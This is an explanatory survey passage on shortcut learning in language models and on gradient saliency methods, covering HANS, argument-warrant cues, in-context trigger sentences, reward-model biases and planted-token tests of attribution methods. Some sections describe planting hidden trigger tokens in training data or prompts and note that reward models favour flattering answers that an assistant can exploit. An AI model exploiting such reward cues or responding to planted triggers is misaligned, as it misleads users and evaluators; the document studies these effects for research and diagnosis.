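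When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data, BERT's accuracy rose to about 100% in all six cells. The architecture could therefore learn the distinctions, but fitting the original data hardly required them. When they repeated the training with some sentence types left out, BERT failed on every passive sentence that entailed its hypothesis, such as "The authors were supported by the tourists" with the hypothesis "The tourists supported the authors". The new training data had included only passives that did not entail their hypotheses, so BERT had probably replaced one shortcut with another.

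Better pretraining also helps. Ravuru and Srivastava trained BERT and RoBERTa on MNLI, and BERT scored about 52% on HANS as a whole while RoBERTa scored 74%.

### Balancing the cues in an argument task

Researchers can also make a cue useless by pairing every example with one in which the cue predicts the opposite answer. *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) does this for a task in which a model must find the unstated assumption, or warrant, that connects a reason to a claim. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The correct warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google. The wrong warrant, that all other search engines redirect to Google, would support the opposite claim.

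The large version of BERT reached 77% accuracy in the best of 20 training runs, only three points below the average for untrained people. But the word "not" was a strong cue. In 64% of the items, only one of the two warrants contained it, and choosing that warrant was correct 61% of the time. A BERT model trained on the warrants alone, without the arguments they were meant to complete, reached 71% in its best run.

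Niven and Kao argue that cues explain all of BERT's performance. Adding the reason to the warrants raised the best score by four points and adding the claim raised it by two, which together equal the six-point gap between the warrants alone and the full input. This calculation is weak because it compares only the best runs and the two gains need not be additive. In the median run, adding either the reason or the claim lowered accuracy.

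The balanced test is much better evidence. Each wrong warrant supports the opposite claim, so Niven and Kao could negate the claim, swap the correct answer, and add the new item to the original test set. Every warrant is then correct once and incorrect once, so any rule that uses only the warrants scores 50%. A BERT model trained on the original data fell to a median of 50% on this test, with a best run of 53%. Niven and Kao conclude that BERT "has learned nothing about argument comprehension". That is a fair description of BERT after training on 1,210 arguments full of cues, but the result does not show how a larger model would perform.

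### Shortcuts from examples in a prompt

A language model can also learn a task from a few labelled examples in its prompt, without changing its parameters. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) showed in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners* that this in-context learning can produce shortcuts too. They used prompts with four labelled texts and added a trigger, such as the sentence "This is a shortcut.", to those with one particular label. They then added the same trigger to test texts with a different label. A model that had associated the trigger with the first label would get these texts wrong.

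On film reviews, the accuracy of the largest model tested, OPT-13B, fell from 96.0% to 62.3%. On another set of reviews, using a single common word as the trigger reduced GPT-2 Large's accuracy from 63.5% to 22.0%, far below chance.

An added sentence might confuse a model without acting as a shortcut, so Tang and colleagues ran two controls. Accuracy changed by less than 7 percentage points when the trigger was only in the prompt, and by less than 4 when it was only in the test texts. The large drops therefore depended on the association between trigger and label. In a prompt with eight examples, one example with the trigger was enough to lower accuracy. A Shakespearean or biblical writing style also worked as a trigger, and a real prompt is more likely to contain an accidental pattern of style than a planted sentence.

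Tang and colleagues also report that larger models are more vulnerable, but their results are mixed. With the sentence trigger on film reviews, the drop grew from 22 points for the 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model to 34 points for OPT-13B. On product reviews, it shrank from 50 points to 35. The two GPT-2 models add little to the comparison because the smaller one scored about 50% even on unaltered texts. All of these models are much smaller and older than today's leading systems.

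### Sentence structure and close variants of a question

The structure of a sentence can itself become a cue. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* tested this in a controlled setting by fine-tuning OLMo-2, a family of open language models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, on 21,606 statements linking pairs of terms, such as a place and its country. Each kind of relation had its own sequence of parts of speech. The researchers then tested whether the models could still complete the pairs when the wording changed.

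The question "Where is Paris located?" illustrates the changes. The synonym version is "Whereabouts is Paris situated?" and the antonym version is "Where is Paris undefined?" A third version replaces words at random but keeps their parts of speech, and a paraphrase keeps the meaning but changes the structure. The table gives the accuracy of the 13-billion-parameter model, with the last column showing its accuracy when the template came from a different subject area.

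| Wording | Template from the same subject | Template from another subject |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 93% | 42% |
| Antonyms | 93% | 56% |
| Random words | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase | 84% | 50% |

The model completed the pairs as accurately with antonyms as with synonyms, so its answers depended little on what the sentence said about them. Random words reduced its accuracy sharply, showing that the sequence of parts of speech was not sufficient by itself. Accuracy on paraphrases in the familiar subject rose with model size, from 53% for the smallest model to 84% for the largest. But larger models still lost accuracy when the template came from another subject.

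The evidence is less clear for models that the researchers did not fine-tune. They had each model classify the sentiment of tweets using many templates, and counted a template as familiar for a given tweet if the model answered correctly with the template's original wording. After they substituted synonyms, GPT-4o scored 69% on familiar templates and 36% on the others. OLMo-2 with 7 billion parameters scored 85% and 48%, while Llama 4 Maverick scored the same on both.

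Because this procedure sorts the templates by whether the model has already succeeded with them, a gap on near-copies will appear whatever made the original wording easy or hard. The result shows that small changes of wording affect these models' performance, but it is weak evidence that an association between syntax and subject is the reason.

### Cues in reward models

Developers often train assistants using a reward model, which scores answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. If the reward model relies on a shortcut, the assistant can earn higher scores by exploiting it. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested five possible cues: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness.

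They had a language model rewrite an answer to exaggerate one of these features, then rewrite the result to remove it. Comparing the two rewritten versions cancels out some of the effects that rewriting has on any text. They made 100 pairs for each feature, gave them to four reward models and three general-purpose models acting as judges, and asked three people to choose the better answer in each pair.

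Across all five features, the models disagreed with the majority of the human judges 39.4% of the time. The models chose a list over plain prose in 89.5% of cases, but this figure overstates their bias because people usually preferred the lists too, and the reward models disagreed with them on only about 15% of these pairs. On vagueness and jargon, the reward models disagreed with people more than half the time. The general-purpose judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) preferred the more sycophantic answer in roughly 75% to 85% of cases, compared with about 50% for people.

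All four reward models were trained on the same human preference data. In a sample of that data, when only one of two answers contained jargon, annotators chose it 54.4% of the time. For list formatting, the figure was 65.5%. The models may therefore have developed a stronger preference from a slight imbalance in the data. The cause is easier to establish when researchers plant the shortcut themselves. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) added a sycophantic phrase to part of a preference dataset and tested the resulting reward models on answers that were flattering but wrong. A standard reward model was vulnerable, especially when much of the data contained the phrase.

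The direction of a bias can vary with the task. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) reports that standard reward models gave markedly lower scores to longer answers on mathematics problems. The comparison used different answers rather than edited copies of the same answer, so the longer ones may have differed in other ways, for example by addressing harder problems.

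Removing a cue such as length can also do harm, because length is sometimes relevant. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes two methods that weakened the link between length and reward. Both also lowered the reward model's overall accuracy, and they more than doubled its failure rate on prompts where people wanted a longer answer. The paper also warns that suppressing one cue may push training towards others that correlate with it, most likely sycophancy and expressed confidence.

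### UNMASK: from a correlation to a tested cue

In all these studies, people chose which cues to test. Ravuru and Srivastava automated that choice in UNMASK, the pipeline that produced the MNLI results described earlier.

1. **Proposing cues.** GPT-4o reads batches of training examples without their labels and suggests surface patterns. It writes each one as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any sentence pair, such as a check for "never" or "not" in the hypothesis. This produced 625 candidates.
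2. **Cleaning up.** A second model, Qwen3-32B, checks the code, and GPT-4o rewrites faulty expressions. Removing errors and duplicates left 172 candidates.
3. **Statistical screening.** The pipeline runs every test on the training sample and looks for associations with a label, correcting for the large number of comparisons. An association must then appear again in examples set aside for the purpose. The ten highest-scoring patterns go forward.
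4. **Screening the model.** For each pattern, the pipeline takes examples where the cue is present but its usual label is wrong. It checks whether the classifier predicts that label more often than it does when the cue is absent. All ten patterns passed for both BERT and RoBERTa.
5. **Editing.** GPT-4o makes a minimal edit that removes the cue. The code confirms that the cue has gone, and Qwen3-32B judges whether the correct label is still the same. If either check fails, GPT-4o tries again with feedback.
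6. **Measuring the shift.** The classifier labels both versions, and the pipeline calculates

Δp = p(label | edited text) − p(label | original text).

Here "label" means the label associated with the cue. If the classifier gives "contradiction" a probability of 0.80 before the edit and 0.70 after it, Δp is −0.10, or −10 percentage points. A cue counts as verified if the average Δp is below −3 percentage points and a paired statistical test gives a p-value below 0.01.

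Nine of the ten cues were verified on BERT and six on RoBERTa, with the same results in all three training runs. The table shows five of the ten cues. An odds ratio of 1 means no association between cue and label.

| Cue | Label | Odds ratio | Edited pairs | Average shift, BERT | Verified on BERT | Verified on RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | entailment | 3.49 | 106 | −15.0 points | yes | yes |
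| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | neutral | 3.26 | 93 | −11.1 points | yes | yes |
| Negation in hypothesis | contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | −7.9 points | yes | yes |
| "There", "is", "was" or "are" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | contradiction | 5.39 | 78 | −6.8 points | yes | no |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | −7.4 points | no | no |

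The evidence that neither model uses the cue with the highest odds ratio is weak. Only 27 edited pairs were available, and the average shift on BERT was almost as large as the shift for negation, which passed the test easily with 421 pairs. Ravuru and Srivastava calculated that the test had only a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed.

The fourth row is better evidence that a model does not necessarily use a correlation in its training data. BERT and RoBERTa were trained on the same dataset and tested on the same 78 edited pairs. Removing the cue clearly changed BERT's predictions, but the average change in RoBERTa's predictions was close to zero.

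On two film-review datasets, the pipeline found sentiment words such as "excellent" and "terrible", with average odds ratios of about 5. Five of these words in one dataset and eight in the other had enough examples to test. None was verified as a cue for BERT, and the average shifts were under one percentage point. Ravuru and Srivastava had expected this, since such words express the opinion that the classifier is supposed to detect.

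However, BERT may still use the word "excellent" despite this result. An edit has to keep the review positive, so the rest of the review must still express approval without the word. BERT could have used "excellent" in the original and other positive wording in the edited copy. The test shows that the word was not necessary for the prediction, but it might still have been sufficient.

### Side effects, missed cues and the inside of the model

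Edits can also make reliance on a cue look greater than it is. When a sentence pair contains several cues, UNMASK normally removes them together, so the measured shift is an upper limit on the contribution of any one cue. A human reviewer also found that five of 50 accepted MNLI edits had changed the relation between the sentences, for instance by softening "never" to "rarely". If the correct label changes in 10% of pairs, even a perfect classifier could show an average shift of up to −10 points, which is comparable to several of the shifts in the table. RoBERTa's near-zero response to some of the same edits suggests that the problem is not that severe for every cue.

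The pipeline also cannot distinguish shortcuts from relevant cues. On online comments labelled as toxic or not, all ten cues passed on both models. The largest shift, about −67 points on BERT, came from removing insults such as "idiot" and "stupid", which most people would consider relevant to toxicity. Several of the other cues were mentions of religious or ethnic groups, which are much better candidates for a shortcut.

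UNMASK can also miss cues. It tests far more candidates than a person would, but only patterns that a line of code can detect, which excludes most cues of topic or style. On one part of a benchmark of human preferences, none of its 95 candidates passed the statistical screening. Ravuru and Srivastava could not tell whether that data had no surface cues or only cues that their code could not express. Gradient saliency is another source of candidates, because it scores every word in an input without a predefined list of cues.

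Behavioural tests also do not show where in a network a cue has its effect. BERT failed on every HANS example that swapped subject and object, yet McCoy and colleagues point to earlier work in which the same version of BERT did well on grammatical tasks that require telling the two apart. The information was probably present in the network but had no effect on the answer. However, BERT would have given the same wrong answers if the information had been missing. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers have to examine or alter the network's activations, as later experiments did for actors' names in film reviews.

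## How gradient saliency scores the words of an input

All variants of gradient saliency start from the same calculation. Take a text of n words, treat each word as one token, and write x₁, …, xₙ for the embeddings. Let f be the output to explain, such as a review classifier's logit for "positive". The gradient for word i is

gᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ,

a list with one slope for each entry in the word's embedding. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients in training, works backwards from the output and produces the gradients for all n words in one pass. The variants differ in where they evaluate the gradient and how they turn it into one number per word.

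### From a gradient to a score

The table shows four ways to compute a single score for each word, using three words with made-up two-number embeddings. "Eastwood" has gradient (3, −4) and embedding (4, 3), "moving" has gradient (2, 1) and embedding (1, 1), and "film" has gradient (1, 0) and embedding (1, 2).

| Score | Calculation | "Eastwood" | "moving" | "film" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-L1 | add the slopes, ignoring their signs | 7 | 3 | 1 |
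| Grad-L2 | square the slopes, add them, take the square root | 5 | 2.2 | 1 |
| Mean | average the slopes, keeping their signs | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Gradient times input | multiply each slope by the matching embedding entry, then add (gᵢ · xᵢ) | 0 | 3 | 1 |

"Eastwood" ranks first on the top two scores and last on the other two. Scores can disagree like this on real models too. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) shows a film review in which Grad-L2 gave the word "eastwood" the highest score and gradient times input gave it the lowest, both for the same BERT classifier. A developer who suspected that the classifier relied on actors' names could have found support for the suspicion in one score and evidence against it in the other.

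Each score describes the effect of a different small change to a word's embedding. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) proves that Grad-L2 gives the largest effect that a small move of fixed length can have. If the embedding of "Eastwood" moves a distance of 0.01 in the most effective direction, the output changes by about 0.05. The mean is proportional to the effect of raising every entry in the embedding by the same amount, and there is no obvious reason to care about that change. Gradient times input describes the effect of shrinking or stretching the embedding. For "Eastwood", the gradient is at right angles to the embedding, so shrinking the embedding slightly has no effect.

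Grad-L1 and Grad-L2 are never negative, so they cannot show whether a word counts for or against the class. Gradient times input can.

Researchers also have to choose whether to differentiate the logit or the probability. For a two-class classifier, the gradient of the probability p is p(1 − p) times the gradient of the logit difference. At p = 0.99 this factor is about 0.01, but it is the same for every word in the text, so it changes the size of the scores but not their ranking.

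### Sensitivity and contribution

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, distinguish local scores, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes, from global scores, which measure how much a feature adds to the output compared with a baseline. Their example is a linear model that predicts an investor's capital in ten years from two investments:

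C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂.

The sensitivities are 1.05 and 10. If the investor puts 1,000 into the first investment and 10 into the second, the first contributes 1,050 and the second 100, compared with investing nothing. The investor needs the sensitivities to decide where to put more money, and the contributions to explain where the capital came from.

Grad-L1 and Grad-L2 measure sensitivity. In a regression experiment, *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) found that plain gradients gave every feature with a linear effect a score close to one, and concluded that they are unsuitable for explaining individual predictions. Gradient times input estimates a word's contribution, which is how far the output would fall if the word's embedding were all zeros. The estimate is exact for a linear model. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations*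 (2019) recommends comparing the two kinds of score separately because they measure different things.

Neither kind directly measures the effect of replacing one name with another, which a counterfactual input tests. Suppose the model is linear and another actor's name has the embedding (3, 4). Replacing "Eastwood" with that name moves the embedding by (−1, 1) and changes the output by 3 × (−1) + (−4) × 1 = −7. Gradient times input gave "Eastwood" a score of 0, so a word can look irrelevant by that measure even when replacing it changes the output substantially.

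### Saturation and integrated gradients

The earlier example of a function that rises to 1 and then stays flat shows a problem called saturation: the gradient can be zero even though the feature matters. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, write this function as

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x),

where ReLU(z) equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. At x = 2, both the gradient and gradient times input are 0.

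Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline b to the input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ gᵢ(b + α(x − b)) dα.

Here gᵢ(z) is the gradient for word i at the point z. As α rises from 0 to 1, the embeddings of all the words move together from their baseline values to their real ones. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average gradient of 1/2 times the distance of 2 gives a score of 1.

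In practice, software averages the gradient over evenly spaced points. With five points (0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2), the score in the example is 0.8, and with 25 points it is 0.96. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that integrated gradients becomes gradient times input when the baseline is zero and the only point is the input itself.

The scores from integrated gradients add up to the difference between the model's output at the input and its output at the baseline, a property called completeness.

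IG₁ + … + IGₙ = f(x) − f(b)

To see why, let h(α) be the output at the point b + α(x − b). By the chain rule, the slope of h at any α is the sum over all words of gᵢ · (xᵢ − bᵢ). Each word's score is the integral of its own term from 0 to 1, so the scores add up to the integral of the slope, which is h(1) − h(0) = f(x) − f(b).

Completeness can be used to check the calculation. If the scores don't add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline, the calculation used too few points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually kept the error within 5%, though they used up to 1,000 for a translation model.

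Completeness fixes the sum of the words' scores but not how that sum is divided among them. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives the first input a score of 1 and the second a score of 0. The Shapley value, which averages over the orders in which the inputs could change, gives each 1/2. Both methods satisfy completeness, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one is somewhat subjective. If a classifier answers "positive" only when a review contains both praise and a certain actor's name, how the score is divided between the praise and the name therefore depends partly on the method.

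### Baselines for text

The baseline is supposed to represent an absence of information. A black image is a plausible choice for many image classifiers, but a sentence has no obvious equivalent. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend embeddings of all zeros. They argue that training tends to give less important words embeddings of smaller magnitude, so a zero embedding represents a word with no importance, although they acknowledge that it isn't a valid input. Other options include the average embedding and the embeddings of special tokens for unknown, masked or padding positions.

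The mask token is best justified as a baseline in models trained with it. BERT, for example, was pretrained to predict words that had been replaced with this token. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses it as the baseline for a diffusion language model, which generates text by filling in masked positions. The paper notes that models trained only to predict the next token have no such baseline, and that zero and padding embeddings are unlike the inputs they were trained on. It also describes the line from the mask embedding to the word embedding as a path of states seen in training. That seems too strong, because training swaps whole tokens, so it includes both ends of the line but not the blends between them.

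Researchers still use the less familiar baselines. *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* (2026), for example, typically uses the padding embedding as its baseline.

Changing the baseline also changes what the score measures. In the linear example, "Eastwood" scores 0 against a baseline of zeros and 7 against the other actor's name. The second comparison is more relevant to a name shortcut, but a researcher can choose it only after suspecting one. In an open-ended search, the baseline has to be generic, and a score near zero may then mean only that the word and the baseline have similar effects.

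### SmoothGrad

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, addressed a different weakness. In an image classifier, they found that the slopes for a single pixel fluctuated sharply between images that looked identical to a person. They proposed adding random noise to the input K times and averaging the gradients:

SGᵢ = (1/K) × [gᵢ(x + ε₁) + … + gᵢ(x + ε_K)],

where each ε is a fresh sample of noise. On images, they saw little improvement beyond 50 samples, but they judged the results by eye.

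The average is still a measure of sensitivity, but over a neighbourhood instead of at a point. It helps with saturation only if the noise is large enough to move some samples out of the flat region. For the function above at x = 2, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 almost never moves a sample to the sloping part, so the score stays at 0. With a standard deviation of 1, about 16% of the samples fall on the sloping part and the score is about 0.16.

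The order of averaging gradients and removing their signs also matters. Sarpong and Commey show that averaging signed gradients gives the exact gradient of a smoothed version of the model. If the software removes the signs first, the result is not the gradient of any smoothed model.

For text, SmoothGrad adds noise to the embeddings. In *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, Ding and Koehn (2021) averaged the gradient over 30 noisy copies and multiplied it by the embedding to score each word. In one of their examples, a transformer predicts "are" after "U.S. companies wanting to expand in Europe", and plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients each distribute the scores differently across the words.

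### Explaining one next word against another

A text generator has a logit for every token in its vocabulary, so a researcher must decide which output to explain. The logit of the predicted token, the obvious option, combines several decisions. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, give GPT-2 the text "Can you stop the dog from", which it continues with "barking". Methods such as gradient times input usually give the highest score to the last word, here "from". That word explains why the next one ends in "-ing", but not why the model predicted "barking" rather than "crying".

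Yin and Neubig therefore differentiate the logit difference between the target and an alternative, which they call the foil:

gᵢ* = ∂(z_target − z_foil)/∂xᵢ.

A word's contrastive score is either the L1 norm of this gradient or the gradient's dot product with the word's embedding. With the dot product, the contrastive score equals the word's score for the target minus its score for the foil. For example, "dog" favours the target "barking" over the foil "crying", and "stop" favours it over the foil "walking".

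They tested the scores on sentence pairs in which a known word determines the correct form of another. For example, "teenagers" requires "themselves" rather than "herself". For GPT-2 and the similar GPT-Neo, contrastive scores generally identified the known word better than ordinary scores did, especially when it was far from the predicted word. This is evidence that the scores agree with grammar, but not direct evidence that they are faithful to the model.

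Contrastive scores suit shortcut research because many tasks for large models are choices between a few answers. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) differentiates the log-odds of "HIGH" against "LOW" when a model rates a patient's risk, after adding up the probabilities of all the tokens for each answer. The same approach would work for a model asked whether a film review is positive or negative.

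Sometimes no single next word is the right target, as when a translator could begin a phrase in several ways. Liu and colleagues then score each input word by its effect on the whole distribution over next tokens. They find the direction in which a small move of the model's final vector changes that distribution most, and compute the gradient of movement in that direction. Differentiating the distance between the original distribution and a slightly changed one wouldn't work, because that distance has its minimum, zero, at the original input, so its gradient there is also zero. Another of their scores measures each word's effect on the model's confidence. Both scores need only one backward pass, but neither shows which answer a word makes more likely.

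### Long outputs

To explain a whole response, researchers usually keep its text fixed and add up the log-probabilities of its tokens:

F = log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(y_L | x, y₁, …, y_{L−1}).

Here x is the prompt and y₁ to y_L are the tokens of the response. A single backward pass gives the gradient of this sum for every word in the prompt. More elaborate methods can require more computation. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026), which also uses second derivatives, scores each output token separately, so the computation it needs grows roughly in proportion to the length of the output.

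In *DeltaTrace*, Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026) avoid saturation without averaging over many points. They run the model on the original prompt and on a copy in which an end-of-text token replaces each word they want to score, keeping the response the same. They then work backwards through the network using secant slopes. An operation's secant slope is the change in its output between the two runs divided by the change in its input. For the saturated function, the secant slope from 0 to 2 is 1/2, and multiplying it by the input change of 2 gives 1, the same score that integrated gradients gave. The word scores add up to the change in F.

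When an operation multiplies two quantities and both change, Liang and colleagues split the joint effect equally between them. Sundararajan and colleagues objected to earlier methods of this type because two networks with identical outputs could receive different scores if they calculated those outputs differently. The objection probably applies to Liang and colleagues' method too, since its splitting rules depend on the individual operations.

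When a model reasons before it answers, keeping the response fixed can hide how a prompt word affects the answer through the reasoning. An actor's name in the prompt might lead a model to write "a masterpiece" in its reasoning and then answer "positive". If only the answer is scored, "masterpiece" may score high and the name low. Liang and colleagues score the full response, so their scores include the name's effect on the word "masterpiece". *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) scores how much each earlier token influences each generated token, so a researcher can trace the effect from the name to "masterpiece" to the answer.

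Word scores are hard to read in a prompt of thousands of tokens, so recent studies combine them. *Read the Scene, Not the Script* (2025) applied gradient times input to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and compared the combined scores of background sentences with those of the question. However, adding signed scores can hide a shortcut, because negative scores can cancel a large positive score in the same sentence.

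Some developers now use these scores in training. *Grad2Reward* (2026) takes a judge model's verdict on an answer, computes gradient times input for each token of the answer, and uses a softmax to convert the scores into shares of the reward. Because of the softmax, even a token that counted against the verdict receives a small positive share.

### Cost and numerical precision

A plain gradient takes little compute. In one example on a single graphics card, Liu and colleagues measured 0.069 seconds for the forward pass and 0.027 seconds for the backward pass. The backward pass skips the parameter gradients that training needs. Integrated gradients repeats both passes at every point on the line, and results differ on whether this works better for large models. *GrAInS* (2025) found it the most reliable gradient method in its setting, while in Liu and colleagues' tests gradient times input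 usually did at least as well. DeltaTrace needs two forward passes and one backward pass. On 16 examples with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, it took about 11 seconds in total and used up to 19 gigabytes of memory.

Rounding can be a more serious problem than the amount of computation required. Large models commonly run in bf16, a 16-bit number format with rounding errors of up to 0.4%, compared with less than one part in ten million for the older 32-bit format. In *More Bits Won't Fix It*, Lee (2026) computed gradients for Google's Gemma-4 models in both formats and compared their directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones.

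In the top third of the network, the similarity was at least 0.96. In the lowest quarter of the 12-billion-parameter model, it fell as the prompt got longer, from a median of about 0.7 for prompts of 200 to 350 tokens to 0.48 at about 730 tokens and −0.13 at about 2,260. With medical images in the prompt, the similarity in the lowest layers was close to zero, whereas in Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B it stayed between 0.67 and 0.93 on the same prompts. Lee could not explain the difference between the models.

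Lee studied gradients used in fine-tuning and gradients of internal activations, not saliency scores. But the gradient for an input word passes back through the same lower layers, so bf16 saliency scores for long prompts on Gemma-4 are probably unreliable. Researchers can check by recomputing a sample of scores in the 32-bit format. *Broken Symmetry in BF16 Attention* (2026) traced another error to FlashAttention, a widely used program for computing attention. Some gradients in its backward pass should sum to zero, but rounding leaves a remainder that distorts later steps. The paper reports this error in training, and nobody appears to have measured its effect on saliency.

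A large gradient may not be meaningful even when it is computed at higher precision. Lee examined the image prompt with the strongest gradients in the lower layers and found that one token accounted for 54% of the squared length of the gradient reaching layer 11. That token represented a dark, nearly featureless patch near the edge of the image, not the lesion that the model had to locate. Much of the sensitivity came through the MLPs of three middle layers. Switching off their output at the image positions raised the model's average loss only from 0.653 to 0.697, so these MLPs had little influence on the answer despite their strong influence on the gradient.

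## Controlled tests of gradient saliency

A saliency score can be numerically correct and still fail to identify the words that a classifier relied on. People cannot detect this failure by looking at a heat map, which colours each part of the input by its score. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed that some saliency methods produced heat maps for an image classifier that looked much like the output of an edge detector. An edge detector traces the outlines in a photograph without using the classifier or its training data. Similarly, a list of opinion words could be used to highlight "terrible" in a negative review without any access to the classifier.

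An explanation is plausible if it matches what people expect and faithful if it identifies what the model used. The difference matters for shortcuts because a model that relies on one is using something people did not expect. To test whether a method is faithful, researchers need a model whose cue they already know, which they can get by planting the cue in the training data.

### The planted-shortcut protocol

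Bastings and colleagues planted shortcuts in three English datasets with two labels each. SST2 contains film-review texts of about 20 tokens, and IMDB contains reviews about ten times as long. Toxicity contains Wikipedia comments, 9% of them toxic. They invented tokens that appear nowhere in the original data, added them to the model's vocabulary, and used them in three kinds of shortcut.

| Shortcut | Rule that determines the label |
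|---|---|
| Single token | One token means label 0, another means label 1 |
| Token in context | The same two tokens determine the label, but only if a third token is also present |
| Ordered pair | If both tokens are present, the one that comes first determines the label |

To plant a shortcut, Bastings and colleagues copied random examples from a dataset, inserted the shortcut's tokens at random positions, and changed the label to fit the shortcut's rule. These copies made the dataset 20% larger. For the two-token shortcuts, they also inserted one of the tokens alone into some ordinary examples without changing the label. For example, "a charming and zeroa fun onea movie" gets the negative label because "zeroa" comes before "onea", while "a charming and zeroa fun movie" keeps its positive label.

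Two checks show that the model uses the planted tokens. On test texts that all contain the shortcut, the trained models scored at least 99.7%. Models of the same design trained on the original data scored 50% on those texts, so nothing else in them predicts the label. Accuracy on ordinary test texts fell by no more than 0.6 percentage points on average. A model could still pass both checks while giving some weight to a review's real opinion when it agrees with the planted label. The researchers therefore tested texts in which the shortcut contradicted the original label, and the saliency results were very similar.

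The main measure is precision at k, where k is the number of tokens in the shortcut:

precision at k = (shortcut tokens among the k highest-scoring tokens) / k.

The researchers averaged this precision over all test texts. If a method ranks one token of an ordered pair first and the other fifth, its precision on that text is 1/2. Ranking tokens at random would give an average of k/n for a text of n tokens, or 0.1 for a pair in a 20-token text.

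### Results for BERT and an LSTM

The comparison includes LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which needs no gradients. LIME makes many copies of a text, masks or deletes a random subset of words in each, and runs the classifier on all of them. It then fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from which words remain, giving more weight to copies close to the original, and uses each word's coefficient as its score.

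Bastings and colleagues tested BERT and an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text one word at a time. The table gives the range of precision across the three datasets. The integrated gradients scores use logits, and LIME used 3,000 copies in which the "unknown word" token replaced the masked words.

| Model | Method | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
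| BERT | Grad-L2 | 0.99 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.96–1.00 |
| BERT | Gradient times input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–0.58 | 0.31–0.50 |
| BERT | Integrated gradients, mask baseline | 0.69–0.99 | 0.50–0.62 | 0.47–0.71 |
| BERT | Integrated gradients, padding baseline | 0.28–0.79 | 0.27–0.47 | 0.14–0.27 |
| BERT | LIME | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.71–0.78 |
| LSTM | Grad-L2 | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.54 | 0.51–0.56 |
| LSTM | Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.35–0.76 | 0.81–0.92 |
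| LSTM | Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.99–1.00 | 0.67–0.95 | 0.80–0.95 |
| LSTM | LIME | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 | 0.66–0.85 |

On BERT, Grad-L2 was nearly perfect in eight of the nine settings and scored 0.87 in the other, the token in context on IMDB, where the texts are longest. On the LSTM, its precision for two-token shortcuts was close to 0.5, the score a method would get by always finding one of the two tokens and missing the other. Gradient times input worked well on most of the LSTM's shortcuts but poorly on all of BERT's.

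A saliency method that found a single token could still miss a pair. Gradient times input found the single token every time on the LSTM, but its precision fell to 0.35 for the token in context on IMDB. A developer who tested the method only on single tokens would have overestimated its reliability.

Technical settings also made a large difference. For the ordered pair in SST2, integrated gradients on BERT scored 0.71 with the mask baseline, 0.31 with zeros and 0.14 with padding. Explaining the probability instead of the logit lowered its score for the single token in Toxicity from 0.69 to about 0.28. This choice cannot change the ranking from a plain gradient, but integrated gradients combines gradients from many points, and using the probability changes their weights. Increasing the number of points from 100 to 1,000 rarely helped. On the same Toxicity test, LIME's score rose from 0.67 with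 100 copies to 0.98 with 1,000, but LIME has to run the classifier on every copy.

Scoring each word by the mean of its gradient values gave a precision of only 0.34 to 0.46 on BERT. Bastings and colleagues use this result to explain why another research group, which had also used the mean, found single-token shortcuts in SST2 only 12% to 13% of the time.

They suggest that Grad-L2 works better on BERT than on the LSTM because BERT has residual connections, which carry each layer's input past the layer unchanged and may make the gradients less noisy. BERT's architecture may also explain the failure of gradient times input. Before its first layer, BERT normalises the vector x at each position, which cancels the vector's length. Stretching x by a positive factor α then leaves the output the same:

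f(αx) = f(x).

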